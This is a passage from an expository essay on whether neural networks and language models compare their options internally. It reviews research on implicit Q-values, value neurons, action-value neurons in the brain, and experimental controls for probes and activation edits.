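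They reason that good next-token scores must account for everything that might follow. If a reward is fixed in advance, the correct score for a token is its immediate reward plus the soft state value of the resulting text, which depends on all possible continuations. Calculating these scores from the reward means working backwards from the ends of responses through every possible state. Calculating rewards from the scores is much easier, because it takes only one subtraction per token and a computer can do all the subtractions at once.

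The papers that find a reward inside a trained model go in this easy direction, starting with the scores and subtracting. Blondel and colleagues' argument for looking ahead concerns the hard direction, and it applies to a model only if its scores are close to correct for a reward that someone specified independently. Such scores do contain information about the future, but training could have put that information there, as it can for an accurate state value, and the model might then produce each score without considering any continuation. Blondel and colleagues also show that the soft Bellman equation follows from the chain rule of probability, which says that the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Any distribution over sequences obeys the chain rule, so a language model's obeying it can't be a sign of planning.

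Specifying the reward also makes the claim testable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used their implicit Q-function to analyse beam search, an outer loop that extends several candidate responses at once and keeps those with the highest total log probability. They assumed that all rewards before the end of a response are zero. The unmodified logits satisfy this assumption only if each logit equals the soft state value of the text that its token leads to. The four constants fail this test, because the logit for a first move west is 2 and the soft state value after it is 2.34. Ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce this equality in language models, because adding a constant to all the logits at one point in a text leaves the loss unchanged. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes up the soft state values along the example responses, and this improved several models' mathematics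 results with beam search. This is evidence that the relabelling can suggest useful training methods, although beam search, which is ordinary code, still does the selecting.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also used the relabelling to train a model. They ran a tree search over reasoning steps to estimate how likely each step was to lead to a correct answer, then trained the model's log probabilities to agree with those estimates. Three rounds of this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 74.6 to 80.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 22.5 to 26.5 per cent on the harder MATH set. The comparisons between steps took place in the tree search that produced the training data.

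*Direct Value Optimization* changes what the logits mean by tying them to a reward that existed before the model did. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) does the same in a simpler setting, where the model writes out a path between two points in a graph. The model receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for any step between unconnected points, and Q-learning trains its logits to approximate the resulting action values. A researcher can calculate the correct values and compare the logits with them, so the claim that these logits are Q-values is testable. If it is true, the model has an accurate score for each token, as a well-trained DQN has for each joystick action, but a softmax or an argmax still has to select among them.

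## Internal value signals that can be read but may not be compared

Researchers have recently found several value-tracking signals inside neural networks. Some track the value of only the current situation, while others track the values of several options at once, which is closer to what a comparison requires. In both cases, the network may use the value for something other than comparing options, or not use it at all.

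### Value neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for state values in language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. The state is again the text so far, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The state value, a V^π, is then the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from this text.

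Their probe is a small network with one hidden layer. It takes the numbers that one layer of the language model produces at a given token and outputs a single estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the estimate at the next token, and the last one towards the actual reward. This resembles the training of a Q-network, but without the maximum over actions.

Xu and colleagues call each number in the layer's list a "neuron". They ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With less than 1 per cent of the neurons left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They called those that remained value neurons.

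These predictions are only modestly accurate before the model starts its answer. The researchers measured how often the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model goes on to solve than to one it fails, so random guessing would score 0.5. The probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone scored 0.62, so part of the signal may reflect how hard a question looks. By the end of the response, the probe mostly scored above 0.8 on another set of maths problems.

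The ablation results are more striking. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero, and repeated this for four early layers:

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy | Range across the four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | – |
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2–37.0% |
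| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4–77.0% |
| Neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% | 75.2–77.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2–74.8% |

The damage also depended on the task. Ablating the value neurons in one layer cut accuracy by 40 percentage points on school maths problems and by 16 on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 4 points on one and fell by 3 on the other.

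Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say only that the neurons might be necessary for reasoning. They don't know whether a probe trained on different samples of the model's writing would select the same neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with those whose activity is unusually large, and removing such neurons could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. Further controls partly address this second concern: removing neurons that other researchers had singled out for extreme activity or influence lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9 points, compared with 38 for the value neurons in the same layer. The contrast between reasoning and recall may also arise because a worked solution is much longer than a recalled fact, so small errors have more opportunity to accumulate.

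The same researchers found what they call dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. These track the change in the model's prospects from one paragraph to the next:

change = γ × V(after the paragraph) − V(before the paragraph)

This formula subtracts a response's value at one moment from its value at another, so it does not compare different responses. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, the change is about 0.4, regardless of what other paragraphs the model could have written.

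Xu and colleagues used a program outside the model to choose between paragraphs. The model wrote four candidates for the next step, the dopamine probe scored each one, and the program kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program picked a candidate at random. The probe's scores therefore help to rank alternatives.

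### How a state value can matter without comparing anything

A state value can be essential to a network's choices without being part of a comparison. So even if the model uses its value neurons when choosing what to write, as the ablation results suggest, it may not be comparing options.

Suppose an agent on the open grid has learned to head towards the goal. It represents this rule as a 1 for the direction of the goal and a 0 for every other direction. It also has an internal state value, V, and multiplies the direction signals by −V to get its logits. With the goal two squares east, V is −2, so the logits are 2 for east and 0 for the rest, and the softmax gives east a probability of 71 per cent. If a researcher sets V to zero, all the logits become 0 and the agent moves at random.

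Ablating V ruins the agent's play, so V is causally important, although it contains no score for east or north. Changing V from −2 to −4 makes the agent more decisive, and changing it to −1 makes it less decisive, but east stays the most probable move in both cases. A language model might use an estimate of its own success in a similar way, such as to set how much checking it does. The ablations can't distinguish this use from a role in comparing alternatives.

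The same problem arises in a much smaller network. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari games with PPO but left the image-processing layers at their random starting weights, so only the later layers and the policy and value heads could learn. In one agent that played Pong expertly, only three of the 64 neurons in the first trained layer were active.

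Norton measured how well each neuron separates the actions of moving up, moving down and staying still. The measure, the Fisher ratio, compares how much a neuron's activity differs between actions with how much it varies within each action. Norton also measured each neuron's correlation with the agent's value estimate:

| Neuron | Fisher ratio for actions | Correlation with value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
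| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Neuron 54 barely separates the actions, but removing it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, on a scale from −21 to +21. Norton concludes that this neuron mainly encodes value, and attributes the drop to the policy and value heads sharing the same three neurons.

That explanation is incomplete. After training, a PPO agent's policy head chooses the moves and its value head has no effect on play. Removing neuron 54 must therefore have lowered the score by changing what reached the policy head. A neuron can affect the choice of action without separating the actions on its own. In Pong, whether to move up or down depends largely on the ball's height relative to the paddle, so the paddle's height is needed but is a poor guide by itself. If neuron 54 carried something like the paddle's height, it would have a low Fisher ratio and still be essential.

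It is also uncertain whether neuron 54 represents value. Its correlation of 0.516 with the value estimate means that it accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation in that estimate, and neuron 42 has almost the same correlation. The measurements, which come from a single trained network, also give no evidence that neuron 54 holds separate scores for moving up and moving down.

### Reading the values of several actions

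*Represented but Not Used* looked for scores of this kind in three language models with downloadable weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models worked through two tasks, one action at a time.

In the first task, the model moves around a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles and has 24 steps to reach a goal. It observes only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has observed so far. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13 per cent of 1,400 maps, and the other two on 55 to 58 per cent. All three often went back and forth between the same squares. In the second task, the model searches a simulated online shop and buys a product. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well the product fits the instructions.

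The researchers trained probes on each model's activity just before it began writing its next action. The grid probe is linear, so each of its four outputs is a weighted sum of the model's activity plus a constant. The target for each move is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal from the square the move leads to. The route must avoid known obstacles but can pass through unseen squares. This target resembles Q* because it assumes perfect play after the move, given what the agent has observed.

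Nobody can calculate exact values for the shop, so the researchers estimated Q^π by letting the model continue 40 times after clicking on each candidate product and averaging the rewards. For each pair of products, they subtracted the activity at one product's code in the prompt from the activity at the other's. A linear probe then predicted from this difference which product was better.

They compared the probes with two rules of thumb. The rule in the grid was to prefer the square closest to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the rule in the shop was to prefer the product whose description best matched the wording of the instructions. The grid probe still ranked the moves correctly where a known obstacle made the grid rule misleading, so it was not just tracking the direction of the goal. The shop probe ranked about 80 per cent of pairs correctly.

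The researchers then checked whether the probe and the model's own choice were right in the same situations:

| Task and model | Both right | Probe right, model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
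| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

The reverse mismatch, with the model right and the probe wrong, was much rarer, occurring in 0.1 to 1.8 per cent of grid situations and 8.3 to 12.7 per cent of shop situations. The researchers call the gap value-policy dissociation and conclude that a language model can represent which action is better and still choose a worse one.

Some of this gap probably comes from the measurement method. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on correct answers from 1,200 maps and the model was not. The target also treats unseen squares as free, but according to the prompt they might or might not be, so a model that cautiously kept to known squares would sometimes be marked wrong. In the shop, the study kept only decisions where the model clicked on at least two different products across repeated samples, which excludes its most consistent choices.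 But caution about unseen squares can't easily explain why an agent keeps returning to the same squares, so many of the grid errors are probably real.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Of all the internal signals described so far, these come closest to the standard for a learned comparison. The probe can read values for several options from the same activity, and the values share a scale. A language model's design includes no dedicated component for them. But we lack evidence that the model compares the values and uses the result to choose.

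In the experiments, the researchers' own tools compare the values. In the grid, the program picks the highest of the probe's four outputs. In the shop, the researchers subtract one product's activity from the other's before the probe receives it. The model may do something equivalent internally, but the values may also have little effect on what it writes. Ma and Rui could similarly read rhyme information in models that did not rely on it.

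The probe may construct values that the model itself never computes. Although a linear probe can't find a route around obstacles by itself, a large network turns its input into thousands of numbers, and some weighted sum of them might approximate distances on such a small grid even if the network's weights were random. Training a probe on an untrained network would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

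The researchers trained another probe to read the distance to the goal from every square, and it was accurate even for squares that require a detour. They describe this as a value map of the whole observed environment. If they are right, the four values next to the agent are entries in that map and might not be scores for moves. The model could have such a map and still choose its moves by a cruder rule, such as heading straight for the goal.

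To test whether the values affect the choice, the researchers edited the models' activity in two ways. One edit was the smallest change that would make the probe rate the preferred move higher and the model's original move lower. This had little effect on the model's preferences in any layer. Larger edits in the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently across the two tasks.

The researchers derived the other edit from naturally occurring changes in the model's activity. For the grid, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked or free, and recorded how this changed the activity and the values that the probe read. From many such pairs, they fitted a linear rule that maps a desired change in the values to the change in activity that usually accompanies it. For the shop, they fitted the rule to pairs of products with different values. These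 learned edits shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in late layers. Random edits of the same size, and edits from a scrambled version of the rule, did not consistently reproduce the effect.

The two edits can differ. Suppose east's value exceeds north's by 2 and two neurons both encode this difference, but only the second affects the choice. A probe might read the first neuron. Changing that neuron to −2 would make the probe's output favor north, but the agent would still go east. Natural changes in the input alter both neurons together, so an edit learned from them would also change the second neuron and the choice.

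This account favours the idea that the model uses its values, but the results also fit a different account. When a square becomes blocked, the values change, but so does everything else that depends on the obstacle. Suppose a third neuron indicates a wall to the east, and the agent simply avoids walls. The learned edit would change that neuron too, and the agent would turn away without comparing anything. The researchers acknowledge that changing the prompt may alter more inside the model than the value information.

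They also combined the probe and the learned edit into a controller. At each decision, the probe identified the best action and the edit pushed the model towards it. On 100 test maps, the success rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 per cent for the larger Qwen model. Average rewards in the shop rose by between 0.03 and 0.09 for all three models. Some of the gain in the grid may come from a separate rule, which replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the highest-scoring valid move. The controller shows that the values are useful for choosing actions, but it is no evidence that the unedited model compares them, because the program selects the action with the best value and then alters the model's activity to favour it.

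### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have spent much longer looking for the values of actions in neural activity, and their experience shows how easily such a search can go wrong. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions that pay off with different probabilities. After a block of trials, the probabilities change and the animal has to adjust. Researchers fit a Q-learning model to the animal's choices, which gives them an estimate of both action values on every trial:

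new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, and only the value of the chosen action changes. The researchers then test whether each neuron's firing follows these estimates. They classify a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing has a statistically significant relationship with exactly one of the two values. Several prominent studies using such methods reported that 10 to 40 per cent of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, were of this type.

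Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the standard test to simulated neurons. Of the neurons that represented an action value, 42 per cent passed. They then simulated neurons whose firing rate drifted at random from trial to trial, unrelated to the task. Again, 42 per cent passed, although only about 10 per cent should have.

The test fails because it treats every trial as independent evidence. Action values change slowly as the animal learns, and the simulated firing rates drifted slowly too. Two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together for a while by chance, and a long run of similar trials then looks like strong evidence of a connection. Adding trials makes false positives more likely for randomly drifting neurons.

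Real neurons showed the same effect. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from a monkey's motor cortex with action values from an unrelated simulation, and the standard test classified 36 per cent of the neurons as action-value neurons. For the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, it classified 23 per cent. They also reanalysed earlier recordings from rats learning a choice task. The standard test classified 32 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons, but only 3.6 per cent passed a stricter test, which required a neuron to follow the values from its own session more closely than values from other sessions. They concluded that the evidence for action-value neurons in the striatum was inadequate, but not that such neurons don't exist.

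Their second objection doesn't depend on drift. They simulated an agent that learns a policy without estimating any action values. It stores a single number, W, and chooses action 1 with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−W))

W rises when action 1 earns a reward or action 2 fails to, and falls in the opposite cases. The agent learns to prefer the better action without ever having a score for either one. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that tracked this agent's probability of choosing action 1, the standard test classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons.

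The probability of choosing action 1 tends to rise with the value of action 1 and fall with the value of action 2, so a neuron that follows the policy is related to both values. But firing is noisy, and often only one of these relationships reaches statistical significance. The standard test then treats the other as absent, even though it exists and was hidden by noise.

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalysing recordings from their own earlier studies of rats and monkeys. They used four stricter tests, which they first checked on simulated neurons that carried no value signal. About 5 per cent of these simulated neurons passed, as expected by chance. With three of the tests, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain area they examined except one part of the striatum. With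 the fourth, the comparison with other sessions that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had used, they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum.

Shin and colleagues argue that this fourth test is too strict for their data. Their sessions had similar sequences of blocks, so the action values in one session often resembled those in another, and the activity of a genuine action-value neuron could correlate with both. The objection is reasonable, and the other three tests make it unlikely that drift explains all of the signals.

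Shin and colleagues' answer to the second objection is less complete. They used the difference between the two action values to represent the policy, and the sum to represent the value of the state. Many action-value neurons also followed the sum or the difference, and at most about 23 per cent in any brain area followed an action value alone. They conclude that most neurons carry mixtures of these signals. This supports the claim that the brain carries information about action values, but makes it harder to say that it keeps a separate score for each action and then compares the scores.

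### Which problem carries over to networks

Slow drift is mostly a problem for recordings from brains. A trained network with fixed weights has no moods or fatigue, and researchers can show it thousands of unrelated inputs in any order. The problem can still arise when they take many measurements from one game or one piece of text, because neighbouring moments resemble each other, or when they study recurrent networks, which carry activity over from earlier steps. Testing a probe on entirely new maps, as *Represented but Not Used* did, protects well against this. Plots of a single neuron's activity over one response, which Xu and colleagues use to illustrate dopamine neurons, are more vulnerable.

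Related quantities are just as easy to confuse here. In a competent network, the value of the situation, the values of the actions, the policy and the difficulty of the task tend to vary together, so a probe trained to predict one may pick up another, such as question difficulty in the case of the value neurons.

The grid study's probe was right in at least a third of the situations where the model was wrong. A probe that read only the model's policy would have made the same mistakes as the model, so it is unlikely that this one was reading the policy rather than action values. It could still be reading distances on a map. Researchers can separate these possibilities with experiments designed to change one quantity while holding the others fixed.

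## Experiments that could reveal a learned comparison

A network's choices alone rarely show whether it compares its options internally. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), researchers trained two versions of a model that picks one of several candidates. One version scored each candidate separately, while the other had an attention layer that let candidates affect one another's scores. The two versions differed by at most half a percentage point on five of seven choice tasks. When candidates differed in fine geometric details, the version without the attention layer did better, at 71.1 per cent against 63.3. Adding candidates did not improve the attention version's results relative to the other's.

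To tell such networks apart, researchers need to work out how their internal signals should behave and then interfere with those signals.

### Three accounts of a good choice

A network could reliably pick the better of two options, A and B, by scoring them separately. It would compute A's score from the evidence about A and B's score from the evidence about B, and a fixed softmax or argmax would pick between them. The grid network with twelve hidden units works this way.

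The network could instead use direct rules, such as "if the goal is to the east, go east," which map features of the situation to an action without scoring either option.

Alternatively, the network could compare the options internally. It would have a score for each option, trained weights would relate the scores, and the result would determine the choice. Only this kind of network meets the five conditions for a learned comparison.

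### A circuit that compares two options

An internal comparison can be as small as two units, one per option. Each unit starts at its option's score, and then both update at once:

new A = ReLU(A − 0.5 × B)

new B = ReLU(B − 0.5 × A)

From 0.7 and 0.5, A becomes 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 and B becomes 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. The next update gives 0.375 for A and −0.075 for B, which the ReLU turns into 0. B can no longer suppress A, so the circuit stays there. Other starting points give:

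| Start (A, B) | One update | Two updates | Three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.375, 0 | 0.375, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.25 | 0.275, 0.05 | 0.25, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.45 | 0.075, 0.3 | 0, 0.2625 |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.425, 0 | 0.425, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, link cut | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5 |

Until one unit reaches 0, each update multiplies the difference between the two by 1.5 and halves their sum. The weaker unit eventually reaches 0 and only the stronger one stays active, so the circuit is a winner-take-all mechanism. In an exact tie, both units shrink towards 0.

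The Sokoban mechanism in which stronger path segments suppress weaker ones works similarly. Researchers have run several of the following tests on it.

### What each account predicts

| Test | Separate scorers | Direct rules | Internal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure before any softmax, argmax or mean subtraction | Scores that don't affect each other | Features and action signals, but no option scores | Scores, then signals that depend on both |
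| Swap the options' places | Each score follows its option | No score to follow | Each score follows its option |
| Raise B's score with A's evidence fixed | A's signal stays the same | No score for B to raise | A's signal falls |
| Move B's score past A's | Only the output step switches | The choice switches where the rule's condition changes | An internal signal switches at the crossing |
| Cut the connection between the options | No connection to cut | No connection to cut | Both signals survive |
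| Improve both options equally | Both scores rise, and the choice stays the same | A preference signal stays the same | Both scores rise, and the same option wins |
| Add a strong third option | The old scores stay the same | Depends on the rule | The old options' signals fall |

No single row is enough. Swapping places, for example, can reveal scores, but it can't distinguish separate scorers from an internal comparison.

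### Finding a score for each option

Researchers should measure before any softmax, argmax or mean subtraction, so that they don't mistake a built-in comparison for a learned one.

The swap test checks whether a signal follows an option or its position. If two products in an online shop swap positions on the page, a score for the first product should move with it. On the grid, if the map is mirrored from left to right, the new value for west should match the old value for east. A signal that stays with the position may reflect a habit, such as clicking on whatever comes first.

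*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes attention heads in language models that select an option in multiple-choice questions. These heads attend to the token that ends the option and copy out a representation of which option it is, from A to D. The copied signal doesn't measure how good the option is, though it could easily be mistaken for a score. Any score would have to be in whatever makes the heads attend to one option over another.

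If researchers find no score that survives swapping, the network may be using direct rules, or it may store its scores in a form that their probe can't detect.

### Raising one option's score

The most informative test raises B's score while leaving the evidence for A unchanged. In the toy circuit, raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers A's final activity from 0.375 to 0.25, but A still wins. The fall therefore can't be explained by a change of choice, as it might be if A's signal fell only when the network switched to B.

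Competition by suppression also predicts that the losing option takes longer to suppress when the two values are closer. If A starts at 0.7, B reaches zero after one update when it starts at 0.3, after two when it starts at 0.5 and after three when it starts at 0.65. *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys choosing where to look, makes the same kind of prediction for neurons. Activity for the rejected option should fall, and the course of the competition should depend on how far apart the values are.

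If A's signal doesn't change, it becomes more likely that the network scores each option separately, at least at the layers the researchers measured. If the signal falls, they still have to rule out normalisation as the cause. Most transformers include layer normalisation, a fixed operation that rescales a layer's numbers to a standard overall size. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the result as a zero-sum dynamic, in which making one component larger shrinks all the others. In a simplified version that divides each number by the square root of the sum of the squares, an A of 3 and a B of 0 become 1 and 0. Raising B to 4 changes the divisor from 3 to 5, so A drops to 0.6.

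Researchers can control for normalisation by recording the divisor in the unedited run and reusing it in the edited one. If a signal's fall then disappears, it came from the normalisation built into the network's design. Dividing every signal by the same number can't change which is largest, so normalisation alone can't produce a winner. Brains may have a similar complication. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that a division formula described neurons' relative value signals when monkeys chose freely, but did poorly when only one option could yield a reward.

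Researchers can also raise B's score past A's in small steps. The toy circuit switches to B when B passes 0.7 if A is at 0.7, and when B passes 0.4 if A is at 0.4. If a network switches when B reaches 0.6, whatever A's score is, it is checking B against a fixed threshold. Separate scorers followed by an argmax also switch when B passes A, so researchers need to find a signal inside the network that switches before the output step.

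### Cutting the connection

In the intact circuit, B ends at 0. Cutting the link in both directions leaves A at 0.7 and B at 0.5, which shows that B ended at 0 because A suppressed it, not because it lacked evidence. Cutting only A's suppression of B gives an even more distinctive prediction, that the weaker option wins. B stays at 0.5 and still suppresses A, which falls from 0.7 to 0.45, then 0.2, then 0.

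Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) ran a broader version of this test in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*. They used PPO to train recurrent networks to choose between goods offered in different quantities and, in some tasks, with different probabilities of delivery. When they removed all the recurrent connections, the networks could no longer choose, but the activity produced by the inputs still carried value information.

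They then averaged the connections between groups of units in 20 trained networks. Units that favoured one good excited inhibitory units, which suppressed the units favouring the other good. Silencing the inhibitory units that signalled the choice reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing their excitatory counterparts.

This is good evidence that training can produce a comparison. The designers specified which units were excitatory and which were inhibitory, but training determined which groups suppressed each other. But the task was much easier than chess because the input supplied the options. Removing every recurrent connection is also an imprecise test, since it destroys the network's memory as well as any competition.

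*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* provides a precedent from neuroscience. It reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparison of values without altering the values of the offers.

If cutting a connection has no effect, the connection may be unimportant, or another part of the network may have compensated for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that after researchers ablated an attention head, the change in the normalisation divisor alone restored a significant part of the lost effect. Other heads can also compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied backup heads, which contribute more once the main heads are removed, in the language model GPT-2 small. With the divisor frozen, the backup heads kept 81 per cent of their extra contribution, so most of it was not a side effect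 of rescaling. Researchers who see no effect from a cut should therefore freeze the normalisation and look for backup heads before concluding that the connection is unimportant.

### Improving both options equally

A network might store only how much it prefers A to B. If A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, this preference is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 if both options improve by 0.2. Separate scores would rise to 0.9 and 0.7. The toy circuit picks A before and after the improvement, but A's final activity rises from 0.375 to 0.425.

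Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a statistical version of this test for neurons. Researchers present situations with different reward probabilities in random order, then check whether a neuron's activity correlates with the sum of the two probabilities, their difference, or both. A neuron that tracks one action value should correlate with both, while one that tracks only the policy should correlate with only the difference. In simulations, 32 per cent of action-value neurons passed both checks, compared with 5 per cent of policy neurons. The method works only if the two values have equal variance, because otherwise their sum and difference are correlated.

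If a signal ignores the shared improvement, it is probably a preference and can't serve as a score for either option. If the signal responds to the improvement, the result is less conclusive. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that a neuron might follow some other mixture of the two values, and that no experiment can exclude every mixture. They suggest studying how the whole population responds instead of labeling individual neurons.

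### Changing the number of options

In a version of the toy circuit with more options, each unit subtracts half the total of all the others. Starting from 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the first unit drops to 0.25 and the other two to 0. Without the third option, the first unit would drop only to 0.45. Separate scorers would leave it at 0.7 in both cases.

The circuit can fail when there are four options. If one unit starts at 0.7 and three start at 0.5, the first subtracts 0.75 and falls to 0, and the other three also fall to 0. A network that compares two or three options might fail in the same way on a larger set, so poor choices among many options don't rule out that it compares a few.

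Removing an option is a milder test. Battista and colleagues found that networks trained only on choices among three goods could immediately choose accurately between two. In networks trained on both kinds of task, activity varied along about two dimensions with two goods and about three with three. This suggests that the networks added the third option to an existing mechanism, although a network that scores each option separately could also gain a dimension for each new option.

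### Controls for probes

Each of these tests can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network of the same design helps guard against this. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) made this comparison for a policy network that builds molecules step by step. Linear probes could read properties such as drug-likeness from the network's activity, but they did essentially as well on a copy with random weights, because the design and the description of the molecule in the input already supplied the information. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) likewise argues that researchers should check their methods against random networks.

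A S and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels. A sound probe should fail to predict these labels. If it succeeds, a flaw in the setup is letting it score well without detecting the information being tested.

The mapping used to look for a comparison also has to be simple. A common way to test for an algorithm is to search for a mapping from a network's activity to the algorithm's variables, such as "A's score", and then check whether patching that activity changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights. With such mappings, researchers could find a comparison in any network. Allowing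 only linear mappings avoids this, but can miss a real comparison that the network stores in a more complicated form.

Researchers should also fit their probes and select units on one set of situations and test them on another. Testing the network itself on new situations also helps. Battista and colleagues trained networks on offers in which quantity and probability never varied together, then tested them on new combinations. The networks still usually chose the better offer, which is hard to explain by memorised pairings.

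Finally, the tests should include situations where the network rejects an option even though its value is higher than in other situations where the network chooses it. Suppose a network rejects A at −3 because B is worth −2, but chooses A at −6 because B is worth −8. A's score should be higher in the first situation, while a signal that the network is about to choose A should be higher in the second. Mistakes are also informative. When a probe's scores favour one option but the network picks the other, as often happened in *Represented but Not Used*, either the network relies on different scores or something overrides the comparison.

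### Controls for edits

An edit to a network's activity may change the network's choice simply by disturbing it, so researchers compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Bush and colleagues used probe directions to push their Sokoban agent onto a long route when a shorter one was available. Edits to the last layer succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 27.8 per cent for random directions. The standard deviation for random directions was 37.9 percentage points, so a comparison with just one random direction could have been badly misleading.

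Editing a network's activity can produce the expected result by a route that the network does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that patching and similar methods often push activity outside its usual patterns, which can activate hidden pathways. In a comparison test, an unnaturally strong signal for option B might suppress option A through a connection that plays no part in ordinary choices.

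Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence. They then trained a method to find edits to a model's internal activity that would switch its answer, for example from "he" to "she". On this pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes depended mainly on the pathways. Checking how unusual the edited activity looked did not expose these cases, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more normal than the others.

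Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers. They forced each later unit to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check worked well when a pathway pushed individual units out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successful edits failed the check. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30 per cent of successful edits of one kind failed it on a grammar task.

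For the comparison tests, the safest edit copies B's activity from a real situation in which B is better. Researchers can then make B better by changing only the input. If A's signal falls in both tests, a hidden pathway is a much less likely explanation.

### When the tests find nothing

A network may compare its options with so many units that interfering with a few has little effect. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) looked for the attention heads that an image-reading model uses to pick the next of several matching panels. Setting the outputs of up to 64 highly ranked heads to zero left the choice unchanged in 87 to 99 per cent of cases. But patching one set of 64 heads with activity from another input moved the choice in 61.9 per cent of cases, while patching random heads never moved it. The researchers concluded that the selection is spread over many heads in six layers. The zeroing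 experiments alone could have suggested that the model had no selection mechanism.

Measuring a whole population can reveal patterns that are not visible in single units. *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* examined neurons while a second offer appeared and the first was presumably still in memory. Neurons that became more active as the value of one offer rose tended to become less active as the value of the other rose, with a correlation of −0.30 across the population. The study treats this as a possible sign of comparison by mutual inhibition, because the opposite responses effectively subtract one value from the other. The same pattern would be weaker evidence in an artificial network, because a direct rule that adds food on the left and subtracts food on the right would also produce opposite signs, without scoring either option.

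The network may also evaluate options without comparing them, by taking the first one that is good enough. For example, a network that accepts any option scoring above 0.6 and considers A first will take A when A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.8. Raising B to 0.9 changes neither A's signal nor the choice, and there is no connection between the scores to cut. If the network considers B first, it takes B. If it considers A first but A scores only 0.55, it rejects A and takes B, even when B scores only 0.65. Researchers can look for this pattern by changing the order of the options and lowering each option's score separately until the network rejects it.

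## A Sokoban network in which competing plans suppress each other

Researchers have run several of these tests on a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found trained weights through which one route for a box suppresses another, then removed those weights to see what changed. The network also has a value head, so we can check whether its value output would have revealed the comparison.

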